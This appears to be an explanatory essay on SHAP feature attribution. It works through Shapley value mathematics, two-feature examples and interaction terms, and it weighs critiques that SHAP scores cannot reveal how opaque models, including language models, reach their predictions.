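# Whether SHAP scores mean anything when the model itself is hard to interpret

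## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) describes a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number. The numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent and the average applicant's at 12 per cent. SHAP divides the 18-point difference among income, age, existing debt and the model's other inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took the arithmetic from the game theory of the early 1950s and proposed it for models that "even experts struggle to interpret". Critics doubt that anyone can learn much from a number about such a model.

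### Models that are hard to interpret

SHAP treats a trained model as a function that takes in numbers and returns a number. Each input is called a feature, and might be an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or a fragment of a word. Training adjusts the function's internal settings, sometimes millions of them, until its outputs fit past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid. This process does not favour functions that a person could understand. After training, the settings are fixed, and anyone with access can run the function on a new case.

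People call a model hard to interpret for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ. One is that the model is secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) counts any proprietary function as a black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict about as well. The owner could end the secrecy by publishing the formula.

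A model may also be too complex to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a test for this called simulatability. A model passes if a person could take the input and the model's settings and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Large neural networks fail. Lipton pointed out that some models usually considered interpretable also fail, such as a very deep decision tree or a linear model with an enormous number of terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be readable, applies the test by capping the depth of decision trees. Publishing the formula of a model that fails the test does not make the model possible to follow. From here on, "opaque model" means a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow even with full access to it.

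Even a simple, open model can also be hard to understand if its inputs mean nothing to the people reading it. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screen reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds, produced the score from over 400 features. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, one of which appeared on screen as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The same team showed clinicians SHAP scores for predictions of complications after heart surgery. In that work, features that summarised a signal were harder to interpret than the signal itself.

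Burrell's *How the machine thinks* gives a slightly different list of reasons a model can be hard to interpret: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity that comes with machine learning at scale. Technical illiteracy describes the reader more than the model. Lundberg and Lee had complex models in mind, but their general-purpose procedure needs only the ability to run the model, so it also works on a secret one if the owner lets outsiders submit inputs.

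### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, asked how much of a group's earnings is due to each member. The question is hard to answer because what a member adds depends on who is already there. Shapley imagined the members arriving one at a time, credited each with the rise in earnings on arrival, and averaged that credit over every possible order of arrival.

A business has an owner and two workers. Each worker produces a profit of 100 if the owner is present and nothing otherwise. Each worker arrives after the owner in half of all possible arrival orders, so their share is 50 each. The owner gets the remaining 100.

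In SHAP, features take the place of people and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. The SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $d$ is the number of features in it. $S$ ranges over every set of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial, so $3!$ is $3 \times 2 \times 1$. The value function $v$ defines what counts as the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The large bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature $i$ becomes known too.

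The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 when $S$ holds both of the other features. These weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average.

Shapley proved that this average is the only one that meets four requirements, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the argument for machine learning in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the whole amount, which for SHAP is the prediction minus the baseline, the average prediction over some reference population. Symmetry requires two features to have equal scores if adding either one to any set of the other features gives the same value. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never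 changes the value of any set. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For the average of two models, each feature's score is therefore the average of its scores for the two models.

The proof starts by subtracting the baseline, so that the empty set has value 0. Any value function is then a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 if all the members of a particular set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, everyone outside $T$ is a null player and gets 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and must share 1 between them, so each gets 1 divided by the size of $T$. By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the weighted sum of its shares in the simple games, so only one division satisfies the axioms.

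Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying Shapley values to individual predictions before Lundberg and Lee did, using a sampling method. A feature attribution describes a prediction by giving each feature a number. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They argued that, among attributions of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: local accuracy (another name for efficiency), missingness (a feature absent from the input scores zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

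The published theorem omits a necessary condition, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee held followed from the others. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gave a counterexample to that claim and then proved the theorem with symmetry restored as a condition. The formula is unchanged. A more serious limit is that the theorem only determines how to divide the amounts $v(S)$ once someone has chosen the value function $v$.

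### Predicting with some features unknown

Most models cannot run with gaps in their input, so SHAP needs values to replace the inputs it leaves out. For example, a credit model that takes income as an input will not produce a prediction without it. The usual solution is to fill the gap with many plausible incomes, run the model on each and average the predictions.

Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values. If all we know about an applicant is that he is 19, marginal SHAP draws incomes from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them from 19-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores conditionally, then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable, which turns the conditional version into the marginal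 one. The two agree when the features really are independent, but researchers have long disputed which is right when they are not. If no feature is known, both give the average prediction, which is the baseline.

For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a credit model adds 3 points for every year in the current job. An applicant with ten years, in a population that averages four, gets a score of 18 points for that feature. The order of arrival doesn't change the score, because each year adds 3 points whatever the other features are. The order matters when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

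### A worked example

The simplest model with an interaction is the product of two features, $f = x_1 \times x_2$. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model then outputs 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Both cards show a 1, so the prediction is 1. Before anyone turns a card, the four combinations are equally likely and only one gives an output of 1, so the average output is 0.25. If only the first card is turned over, the output depends on the second, which is a 1 half of the time, so the average is 0.5. Turning over only the second card also gives 0.5. With both face up, the output is 1. These four numbers are the values of the four sets of face-up cards.

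The two features can come in either order. If $x_1$ comes first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.25 and $x_2$ gets 0.5. In the other order, the credits swap. Each feature's score is its average credit, (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. The two scores add up to 0.75, which is the prediction of 1 minus the baseline of 0.25.

A score of 0.375 for $x_1$ means that learning that $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected output over the reference population by 0.375, averaged over the orders in which one could learn the inputs. Leaving out the averaging or the reference population would change the claim.

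The simple games in Shapley's proof can be used to break down each feature's score of 0.375. Knowing either feature alone is worth 0.25, but knowing both is worth 0.75. The extra 0.25 comes from the interaction between the features, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Each score is therefore 0.25 from the feature alone plus 0.125 from the interaction, but the score by itself doesn't show these two parts.

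The other three inputs follow in the same way.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In the first two rows, $x_1$ has the same value but different scores because $x_2$ changes. A SHAP score therefore applies to a feature in one particular case, and "$x_1$ equals 1" has no single score that holds for all inputs.

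A SHAP score also depends on the baseline, which is the starting point the prediction is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use the same function and input as the example above, but replace the average with a single fixed baseline. Starting at (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. Starting at (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets the full 1, because only the second changes. (They compute the latter case with a related method called Integrated Gradients, but the Shapley formula gives the same result.) Both answers are valid because they compare the prediction with different baselines.

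### Attribution, explanation and interpretability

The pair (0.375, 0.375) is an attribution. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from explanation and interpretability, though writers often use the three terms interchangeably. In their usage, interpretability is a property of the model: how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. The multiplication model is fully interpretable, whether or not anyone computes SHAP scores for it. Explanation is a broad category that includes similar past cases, rules, and statements of what would have changed the outcome ("had $x_2$ been 0, the output would have been 0"). Attribution is narrower and means splitting one prediction into a number per feature.

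SHAP is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model is trained. Lipton contrasted such explanations with transparency, which lets a person see how a model works. A post-hoc explanation may offer useful information without revealing the mechanism. Lipton observed that people explain their own decisions this way all the time, without showing how their brains reached them.

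Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they proposed substituting a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. For the two cards, the explanation model is 0.25, plus 0.375 if the first card is face up, plus 0.375 if the second is. It gives the right value when neither card is face up and when both are. With one card face up, it gives 0.625, but the true expected output is 0.5. A sum of separate terms cannot match a product in all four cases, and efficiency guarantees a match only when neither card or both cards are face up.

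### Estimated and exact scores

Computing SHAP scores exactly requires averaging the model's output over many runs for every possible set of features. Two features make four sets, twenty make 1,048,576, and thirty make more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for full enumeration at about twenty features, so software usually estimates the scores.

One way to estimate the scores is to draw orders of the features at random and average each feature's credit over those orders. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, treats the scores as the coefficients of a linear regression. It runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits the regression to the results, weighted so that fitting all the sets would give the exact Shapley values. For neural networks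 they offered a faster method, Deep SHAP, which is exact only for some simple architectures and a heuristic for others.

Models built from decision trees are an exception. TreeSHAP, an algorithm later developed by Lundberg and others, uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact scores without enumerating the sets of features. Its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth. The scores are exact for a given value function, meaning they have no sampling error. TreeSHAP offers two value functions, and when features are correlated, they produce different scores for the same prediction.

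### How widely people use it

Van Batenburg found more than 29,000 citations of the 2017 paper on Google Scholar. In medicine, where much of the data comes in tables, SHAP is often the default. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, found that 22 of the studies it covered, about a third, used a dedicated explanation method, and 21 of those used SHAP. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of work on sepsis in intensive care, found that SHAP was also the most common choice among the 64 studies that used such a method.

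SHAP is less common in some other areas of medicine. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, also from 2026, 61 studies used an explanation method, but 45 relied on plain rankings of feature importance and only 9 on SHAP. The 2026 review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies, of which only 16 reported any explanation method and 7 used SHAP.

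Banks and insurers also use SHAP. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were already using AI. According to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81 per cent of the respondents who use AI use some explanation method, and the most popular are feature importance and Shapley values.

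The formula applies to a single prediction, but SHAP is often used to summarize a whole dataset. The lifestyle studies usually present a chart that ranks features, most often twenty, across all the data. The sepsis review likewise found that researchers favored overall rankings over explanations for individual patients.

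## Whether SHAP inherits the opacity of the model

Some critics think that SHAP scores for an opaque model are no easier to understand than the model, so the opacity simply passes to the scores. Their argument has three premises:

1. A score gives the size of a feature's effect on the output, but not how the model produced that effect.
2. Models that work in different ways can have the same scores.
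3. A score is only as readable as the feature it belongs to.

They conclude that the scores leave the model's mechanism as obscure as before. Each premise is true of at least some models, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow.

### How much and how

A model's "mechanism" can mean the steps of its calculation or the rule that links its inputs to its outputs. SHAP cannot reveal the steps, because each score is an average of changes in the output. Two programs that give the same output for every input therefore have the same scores, even if one is a neural network with millions of parameters and the other is a lookup table. Any method that only runs a model and records the results has this limit. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for the inputs that matter as a precursor to work on how a model computes with them.

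It is fairer to expect SHAP to reveal a model's rule than its internal settings. A loan applicant has little use for those settings, but she may want to know whether a higher income counts for less at her age. That is a fact about the model's inputs and outputs, which SHAP uses to compute its scores. The critics therefore need their second premise, that models with different rules can have the same scores.

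### Two models with the same scores

Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Model A outputs 1 if the features are equal and 0 if they differ. Model B outputs half their sum. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1, and both have a baseline of 0.5.

In Model A, learning that $x_1$ is 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5, because $x_2$ is as likely to differ from $x_1$ as to match it. Learning that $x_2$ is also 1 raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first gets a credit of 0 and the other gets 0.5, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. In Model B, each feature adds 0.25 whether it comes first or second. The scores for (1, 1) are therefore 0.25 and 0.25 in both models.

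If both features change to 0, Model A still outputs 1 because the features still match, while Model B outputs 0. Someone who had only the prediction, the baseline and the two scores for (1, 1) could not have known which output to expect.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output of A | Scores in A | Output of B | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |
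| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The whole table does distinguish the models. The scores for every possible input always determine a model's rule, because adding an input's scores to the baseline gives the model's output (this is efficiency again). But anyone who can compute all those scores could have listed the outputs directly. With twenty yes-or-no features, that list has more than a million rows, and people usually look at the scores for one case or a sample of cases.

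Model A is also not opaque, since its rule fits in a sentence, but the scores for (1, 1) still don't show that rule. SHAP loses information by reducing a rule to one number per feature, whether or not the model is complex. A reader can recover what the scores left out by looking up a simple model's rule, but an opaque model has no readable rule to consult, and in this sense the opacity remains.

### How SHAP splits an interaction

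In the earlier example of the two cards, SHAP divided the interaction equally between the two features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general rule. They write the prediction as the baseline plus a term for each feature alone, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on. The SHAP score of feature $i$ is then

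$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

where $j$ and $k$ range over the other features. Here $f_i$ is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ alone becomes known. The pair term $f_{ij}$ is what knowing both features adds beyond the sum of their separate effects, and the larger groups follow the same pattern. As in Shapley's proof, the members of a group share its term equally.

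For the input (1, 1), Model A has a separate effect of 0 for each feature and a pair term of 0.5. Model B has a separate effect of 0.25 for each feature and a pair term of 0. SHAP splits the pair term equally between the two features, so each feature scores 0.25 in both models. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or of complex interactions.

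The terms can also cancel, so a feature that the model uses heavily can get a score of zero. Suppose that two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the model is $f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the output is −1 and the baseline is 0. The first feature's separate effect is 1 and its half of the pair term is −1, so its score is 0. The second feature has no separate effect, so its score is just its half of the pair term, −1. Yet changing the first feature to −1 would move the output from −1 to 1.

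### Additive models

The critics' second premise fails for additive models, which have no interactions between two or more features for SHAP to split. For example, a model might add a curve for age to a curve for income. As with the earlier linear credit model, the order in which features arrive doesn't matter, so the marginal SHAP score for age is the height of the age curve at the applicant's age minus the curve's average height.

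Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this recovery is exact for marginal SHAP even when the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP needs independent features, because otherwise learning someone's age also changes what one expects their income to be. To test the result, they trained a model without interactions on Folktables, a collection of American census data, and estimated the scores with the standard Kernel SHAP software. For the feature recording where a person works, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

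An outsider with SHAP scores for enough people could therefore redraw every curve of a secret additive model, each up to a constant. The outsider would learn the whole rule, not just the importance of each feature.

Plotting a feature's marginal SHAP scores against its values for many cases therefore tests whether a model of unknown form is additive. In an additive model, cases with the same value have the same score, so the points fall on a single curve. In Model A, cases with $x_1 = 1$ have scores of 0.25 or −0.25, depending on $x_2$. This vertical scatter is a sign of interaction. If no feature has any scatter, each score depends only on its own feature. The baseline plus the scores equals the prediction, so the model must then be additive over those cases.

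Few of the models that people use SHAP on would pass. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interacting groups in four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The additive models, which have no interactions by construction, predicted fairly well, though on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar past cases, had very high degrees of interaction and tended to predict worse than the additive model. But anyone can explain one of its predictions by showing those past cases, so a model can be poorly suited to SHAP and still be easy to explain in another way.

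### Interaction scores

One fix is to report the interactions instead of splitting them. For Model A at (1, 1), the report would give 0 for each feature and 0.5 for the pair, which would distinguish Model A from Model B. Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of such reports, called n-Shapley values, in which $n$ is the size of the largest group that gets its own score. These are ordinary SHAP scores when $n = 1$ and the full list of terms when $n$ equals the number of features. If a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, marginal scores for groups of up to $n$ features recover its terms exactly.

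The list of feature combinations grows quickly. Twenty features have 190 pairs, already more than most readers could make sense of, as well as 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. A hundred features have more than 75 million groups of five.

Large interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose output alternates between 0 and 1 from one square to the next, in any number of dimensions. Model A is a checkerboard with two squares on each side. The function's entire effect comes from a single interaction among all the board's features. They could estimate this interaction precisely in three dimensions with enough samples, but in seven dimensions, with up to a million samples, they could only detect it. Using too few samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

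Many models may have only a few important interactions. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for the few large ones without listing the rest. Butler and colleagues estimate that it needs about 20,000 runs of the model for groups of up to five among 100 features. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on their finding that when a group of words has a strong joint effect in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. For movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the longer list. The repaired explanation may therefore have no more entries than the review has words, though many entries will describe several words together.

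To measure what scores for single words miss, Butler and colleagues blanked out random groups of words, sentences or image patches in movie reviews, two sets of reading questions and a set of captioned images. They then compared how well ProxySPEX and the LASSO, a linear regression with one weight per feature, predicted the model's output. ProxySPEX's predictions were roughly 15 to 25 per cent better, and they kept improving with more data after the LASSO's had stopped. Butler and colleagues did not run SHAP in this comparison, but they cite *SPEX* for the finding that SHAP predicts such outputs much worse than the LASSO, and sometimes worse than always guessing the average.

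That comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, as Model A shows. At (1, 1), its expected output is 0.5 with no feature known, 0.5 with either one known, and 1 with both. Adding up the SHAP scores gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which accounts for a third of the variation. The best pair of weights accounts for two-thirds if it doesn't have to match the first and last values. SHAP has to match both exactly, because they are the baseline and the prediction, so it fits the two middle values less closely. Still, no set of separate weights can account for the remaining third, because it comes from the interaction between the features.

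### Pixels and tokens

SHAP scores for a bank's model belong to features that people understand, such as "income" and "years in job". An image model's features are pixels, and a score for the pixel in row 40, column 112 means little by itself. People therefore view the scores together as a coloured map over the picture, but they have to identify the object under the bright area themselves. If that area covers a dog's ears, the scores do not show whether the model used the ears' shape, their colour or their edge against the background.

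Rudin illustrates this with a picture of a dog and two maps of the areas a network relied on, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so showing only the one for the correct label would give false confidence. These were attention maps. SHAP has an advantage over them because, by efficiency, two labels whose predictions differ from their baselines by different amounts cannot have identical scores. But the scores can still highlight the same part of the dog for both labels, and the reader still learns which part of the image mattered without learning how the network used it.

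A similar problem arises with language models, where the inputs being scored are tokens (words or fragments of words). Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" appears in both, and the match supports the verdict. A high score for "Rodney" does not show that the model compared the two names. As with Model A, the output depends on whether two inputs agree, which separate scores for each input cannot show.

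Removing a token also changes the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with the field "Age: 50". Deleting the token "5" leaves "Age: 0". The model then responds to a prompt about a newborn, so the change in its output does not measure what the age contributed.

Another option is to replace the missing word with a special mask marker. Some models, such as BERT, were trained with that marker. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that generate text one token at a time have no trained equivalent. For these models, a blank or filler token is an unfamiliar input, and part of the score may reflect the model's response to that unfamiliarity.

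Chaudhary and colleagues remove each field whole to avoid leaving broken ones. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on rows of data written out as text. One dataset had 48,842 people and 14 features, and was used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other had 1,025 heart patients and 13 features. For each case, they ran the model on up to 800 combinations of fields and measured how close its answer probabilities stayed to those for the full prompt. A field's score is the average closeness with the field present minus the average with it absent.

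They then deleted fields in order of score. The model's confidence in its original answer fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or followed the SHAP ranking of XGBoost, a tree model trained for the same task. On the income data, the two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.65, so the models relied on similar but not identical fields. The test shows that the scores, which are themselves computed by deleting fields, predict the effect of deletion, but it doesn't show what the model does with a field.

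These scores also differ from ordinary SHAP scores. The method estimates them by sampling and doesn't use the exact Shapley weights. It measures how far the answer moves but not in which direction, so a high score for age could mean that age raised the predicted chance of a high income or lowered it. It then subtracts the lowest score from all of them and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the lowest-scoring field always gets zero, even if it mattered.

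When a language model writes free text, its output isn't a number that SHAP can divide among the features. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms, with each symptom as a feature. They turned each answer into a number by measuring its similarity in meaning to the answer for the full list. A symptom's score is therefore its contribution to keeping the answer the same, not to the likelihood of a disease.

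Language models also choose their words partly at random, which can break efficiency. With two symptoms, the model's output for the first alone is added in that symptom's score and subtracted in the other's. These terms cancel when the scores are added up, unless the model gives a different answer each time. Naudot and colleagues show that storing the first answer and reusing it restores efficiency, but they warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is.

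Scores are easier to read when the units are larger, because a field, a sentence or an object in a photograph has a meaning that a token or a pixel lacks. But larger units give less detail. A score of 0.4 for a sentence doesn't show which of its words mattered, or whether the model's output depended on the meaning a reader would take from it. The person running SHAP chooses the units, so people can fix at least part of the problem of unreadable features.

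### Whether a faithful explanation would be the model

Rudin makes a more general argument that would apply even if the features were readable. If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Anyone who could understand the explanation could then understand the model, so the model would already be interpretable. An understandable explanation of a model that is not interpretable must therefore differ from it somewhere, which is why Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

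A short list of SHAP interaction scores leaves out part of the model's rule, but a complete list can be as hard to follow as the model itself.

The usual reply is that every explanation is a summary. Sun describes explanations of language models as simplified approximations by nature, and Naudot and colleagues say much the same of feature attribution. A doctor who attributes a fever to an infection leaves out most of the biology and is still right, so Rudin can't infer that an explanation is wrong just because it is incomplete.

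The score of 0.25 in Model A correctly gives the average change in the expected output, but it doesn't follow that the feature adds 0.25 by itself, or that the output would fall without it. Rudin's figure of 90 per cent agreement is about explanations that imitate a model over many cases, whereas SHAP describes one case at a time, and its scores always match the prediction for that case. This match shows less than it may seem to, since infinitely many other pairs of numbers also add up to the 0.5 difference between the prediction and the baseline.

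Rudin partly accepts this reply. She considers many so-called explanations useful summary statistics of a model's predictions, and suggests calling them "summaries" or "trends", which would mislead fewer people. The remaining disagreement is about what the scores can be used for. A summary is enough when the reader doesn't need the information it omits or can check it another way. An engineer who sees a high score for a patient's record number has found something to investigate, whatever the rest of the model's rule is. A judge deciding whether a risk score treats a defendant properly may need to know how the features interact, but SHAP splits the effects of interactions among the features, and the judge cannot recover them from the SHAP scores.

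SHAP scores can narrow down what a model does, so the conclusion that they leave it "as obscure as before" goes too far. At (1, 1), scores of 0.25 and 0.25 rule out every model that ignores one of the features, because an ignored feature would score zero. There is a proof, however, that for rich enough classes of models the scores are uninformative in a precise sense. The premises support only the narrower claim that a reader can't reconstruct the model's rule from the scores without also knowing that the model is additive or has interactions of only a few features.

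### Models with attributions built in

Some researchers would rather change the model than improve post-hoc explanations of it. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call post-hoc scores "rationalizations" because the model never used them to reach its prediction. They argue that methods such as SHAP rest on the assumption that the model contains attributions to discover, and that most models do not. This objection is fair against anyone who takes a SHAP score for a quantity inside the model, but it is too strong if one reads the score as a defined average, since that average exists whether or not the model computed it.

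Their alternative for images, called a PiNet, uses a neural network to compute a coefficient for every pixel. It then multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results to get the prediction. The coefficients are different for each image. Unlike SHAP scores, they are part of the calculation, so changing one changes the prediction by a known amount.

This alone does not make the coefficients informative. Lobet and Chiaromonte tested several versions of PiNets on artificial pictures of shapes, where they knew which pixels mattered. One version with a simple final stage classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes barely better than chance. Versions with a more suitable design did much better, and before any tuning they beat Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method for images. With tuned thresholds for both methods, PiNets needed further training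 techniques to match Grad-CAM. The study did not compare PiNets with SHAP.

Model A shows why built-in coefficients can mislead. One could build it as

$$1 + (x_2 - 1)\,x_1 + (x_1 - 1)\,x_2$$

or as

$$1 + (2x_2 - 1)\,x_1 - x_2$$

and both give the right output for all four inputs. At (1, 1), the first version has coefficients of 0 and 0, while the second has 1 and −1. Each pair is faithful to its own calculation, yet the two models follow the same rule. To understand why the coefficients have these values, a reader has to understand the functions that produce them, and in a PiNet those functions are a neural network. Lobet and Chiaromonte themselves describe the design as shifting the black box to the coefficients.

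Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs apply a related idea to language. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer near the end that represents the text so far as a sum of concepts, such as a topic or a tone. They prepared over 33,000 labelled concepts for the training data, and the model can also form unlabelled ones. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept by editing the same quantity that the model uses.

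This answers part of the complaint about unreadable features, because "Mediterranean cuisine" means more to a reader than a fragment of a word. It also limits interactions at the last step, where the contributions are added together. Applied to the contributions as features, marginal SHAP would return each one minus its average. The model was also trained on text with masked words, so masked inputs resemble its training data. The team uses that mask as the baseline when scoring input tokens, though with Integrated Gradients rather than Shapley values.

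In the team's own tests, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer holds only 4 per cent of its parameters. The rest of the network, which turns text into concepts, is about as hard to follow as any other language model, and Madsen and colleagues say their kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". They also warn that a concept can carry more information than its label suggests. If the concept labelled "sports" has picked up information about gender, its contribution to the next word is still exact, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand that contribution.

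## What SHAP scores reveal about an unknown model

The SHAP scores that Models A and B share for the input (1, 1) still rule out many other models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether an explanation rules out enough models to be informative. It proves that the SHAP scores for a single input fail this test for some large classes of models, including decision trees of unlimited depth.

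### The models that remain possible

Suppose a loan applicant knows the class of model that the bank uses, such as decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row, but not which model in that class. Call the class $\mathcal{F}$ and the bank's model $f$. When she learns the output for her own case, $x_0$, she can discard every model that would have given a different output. The candidates that remain are

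$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\}$$

where $g$ stands for any candidate. If the bank also sends her SHAP scores, written $\phi(f, x_0)$, she can discard the candidates that would have given her different scores:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \phi(g, x_0) = \phi(f, x_0) \,\}$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it lets the applicant discard at least one candidate model. An explanation fails this test if it only repeats the prediction or if the bank invents it without consulting the model. But a nearly worthless explanation can pass. A decision tree's output is flat except at the borders between its groups of cases, so its slope is zero at almost every point. Telling the applicant that the slope at her case is zero rules out only the trees with a border exactly through her case.

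An informative explanation must make $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Comparing the two requires a measure of complexity that applies to a whole set of models.

### Fitting coin flips

Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory of how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ cases at random from the population and flip a coin for each, labelling it $+1$ or $-1$. Multiply a model's output for each case by the label and average the results, which gives a high number if the outputs agree with the labels. Find the model in the set with the highest average. The complexity is what this best average comes to over all possible draws and coin flips:

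$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th case and $\sigma_i$ is its label, $\sup$ gives the best value any model in the set can reach, and the two $\mathbb{E}$s average over the draws and the coin flips. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible complexity is 1. A set that reaches it contains a model that matches any given labels, so knowing that the bank's model belongs to the set doesn't help us predict how it treats other people. A set with a single model has a complexity of 0, because coin flips agree with that model as often as they disagree.

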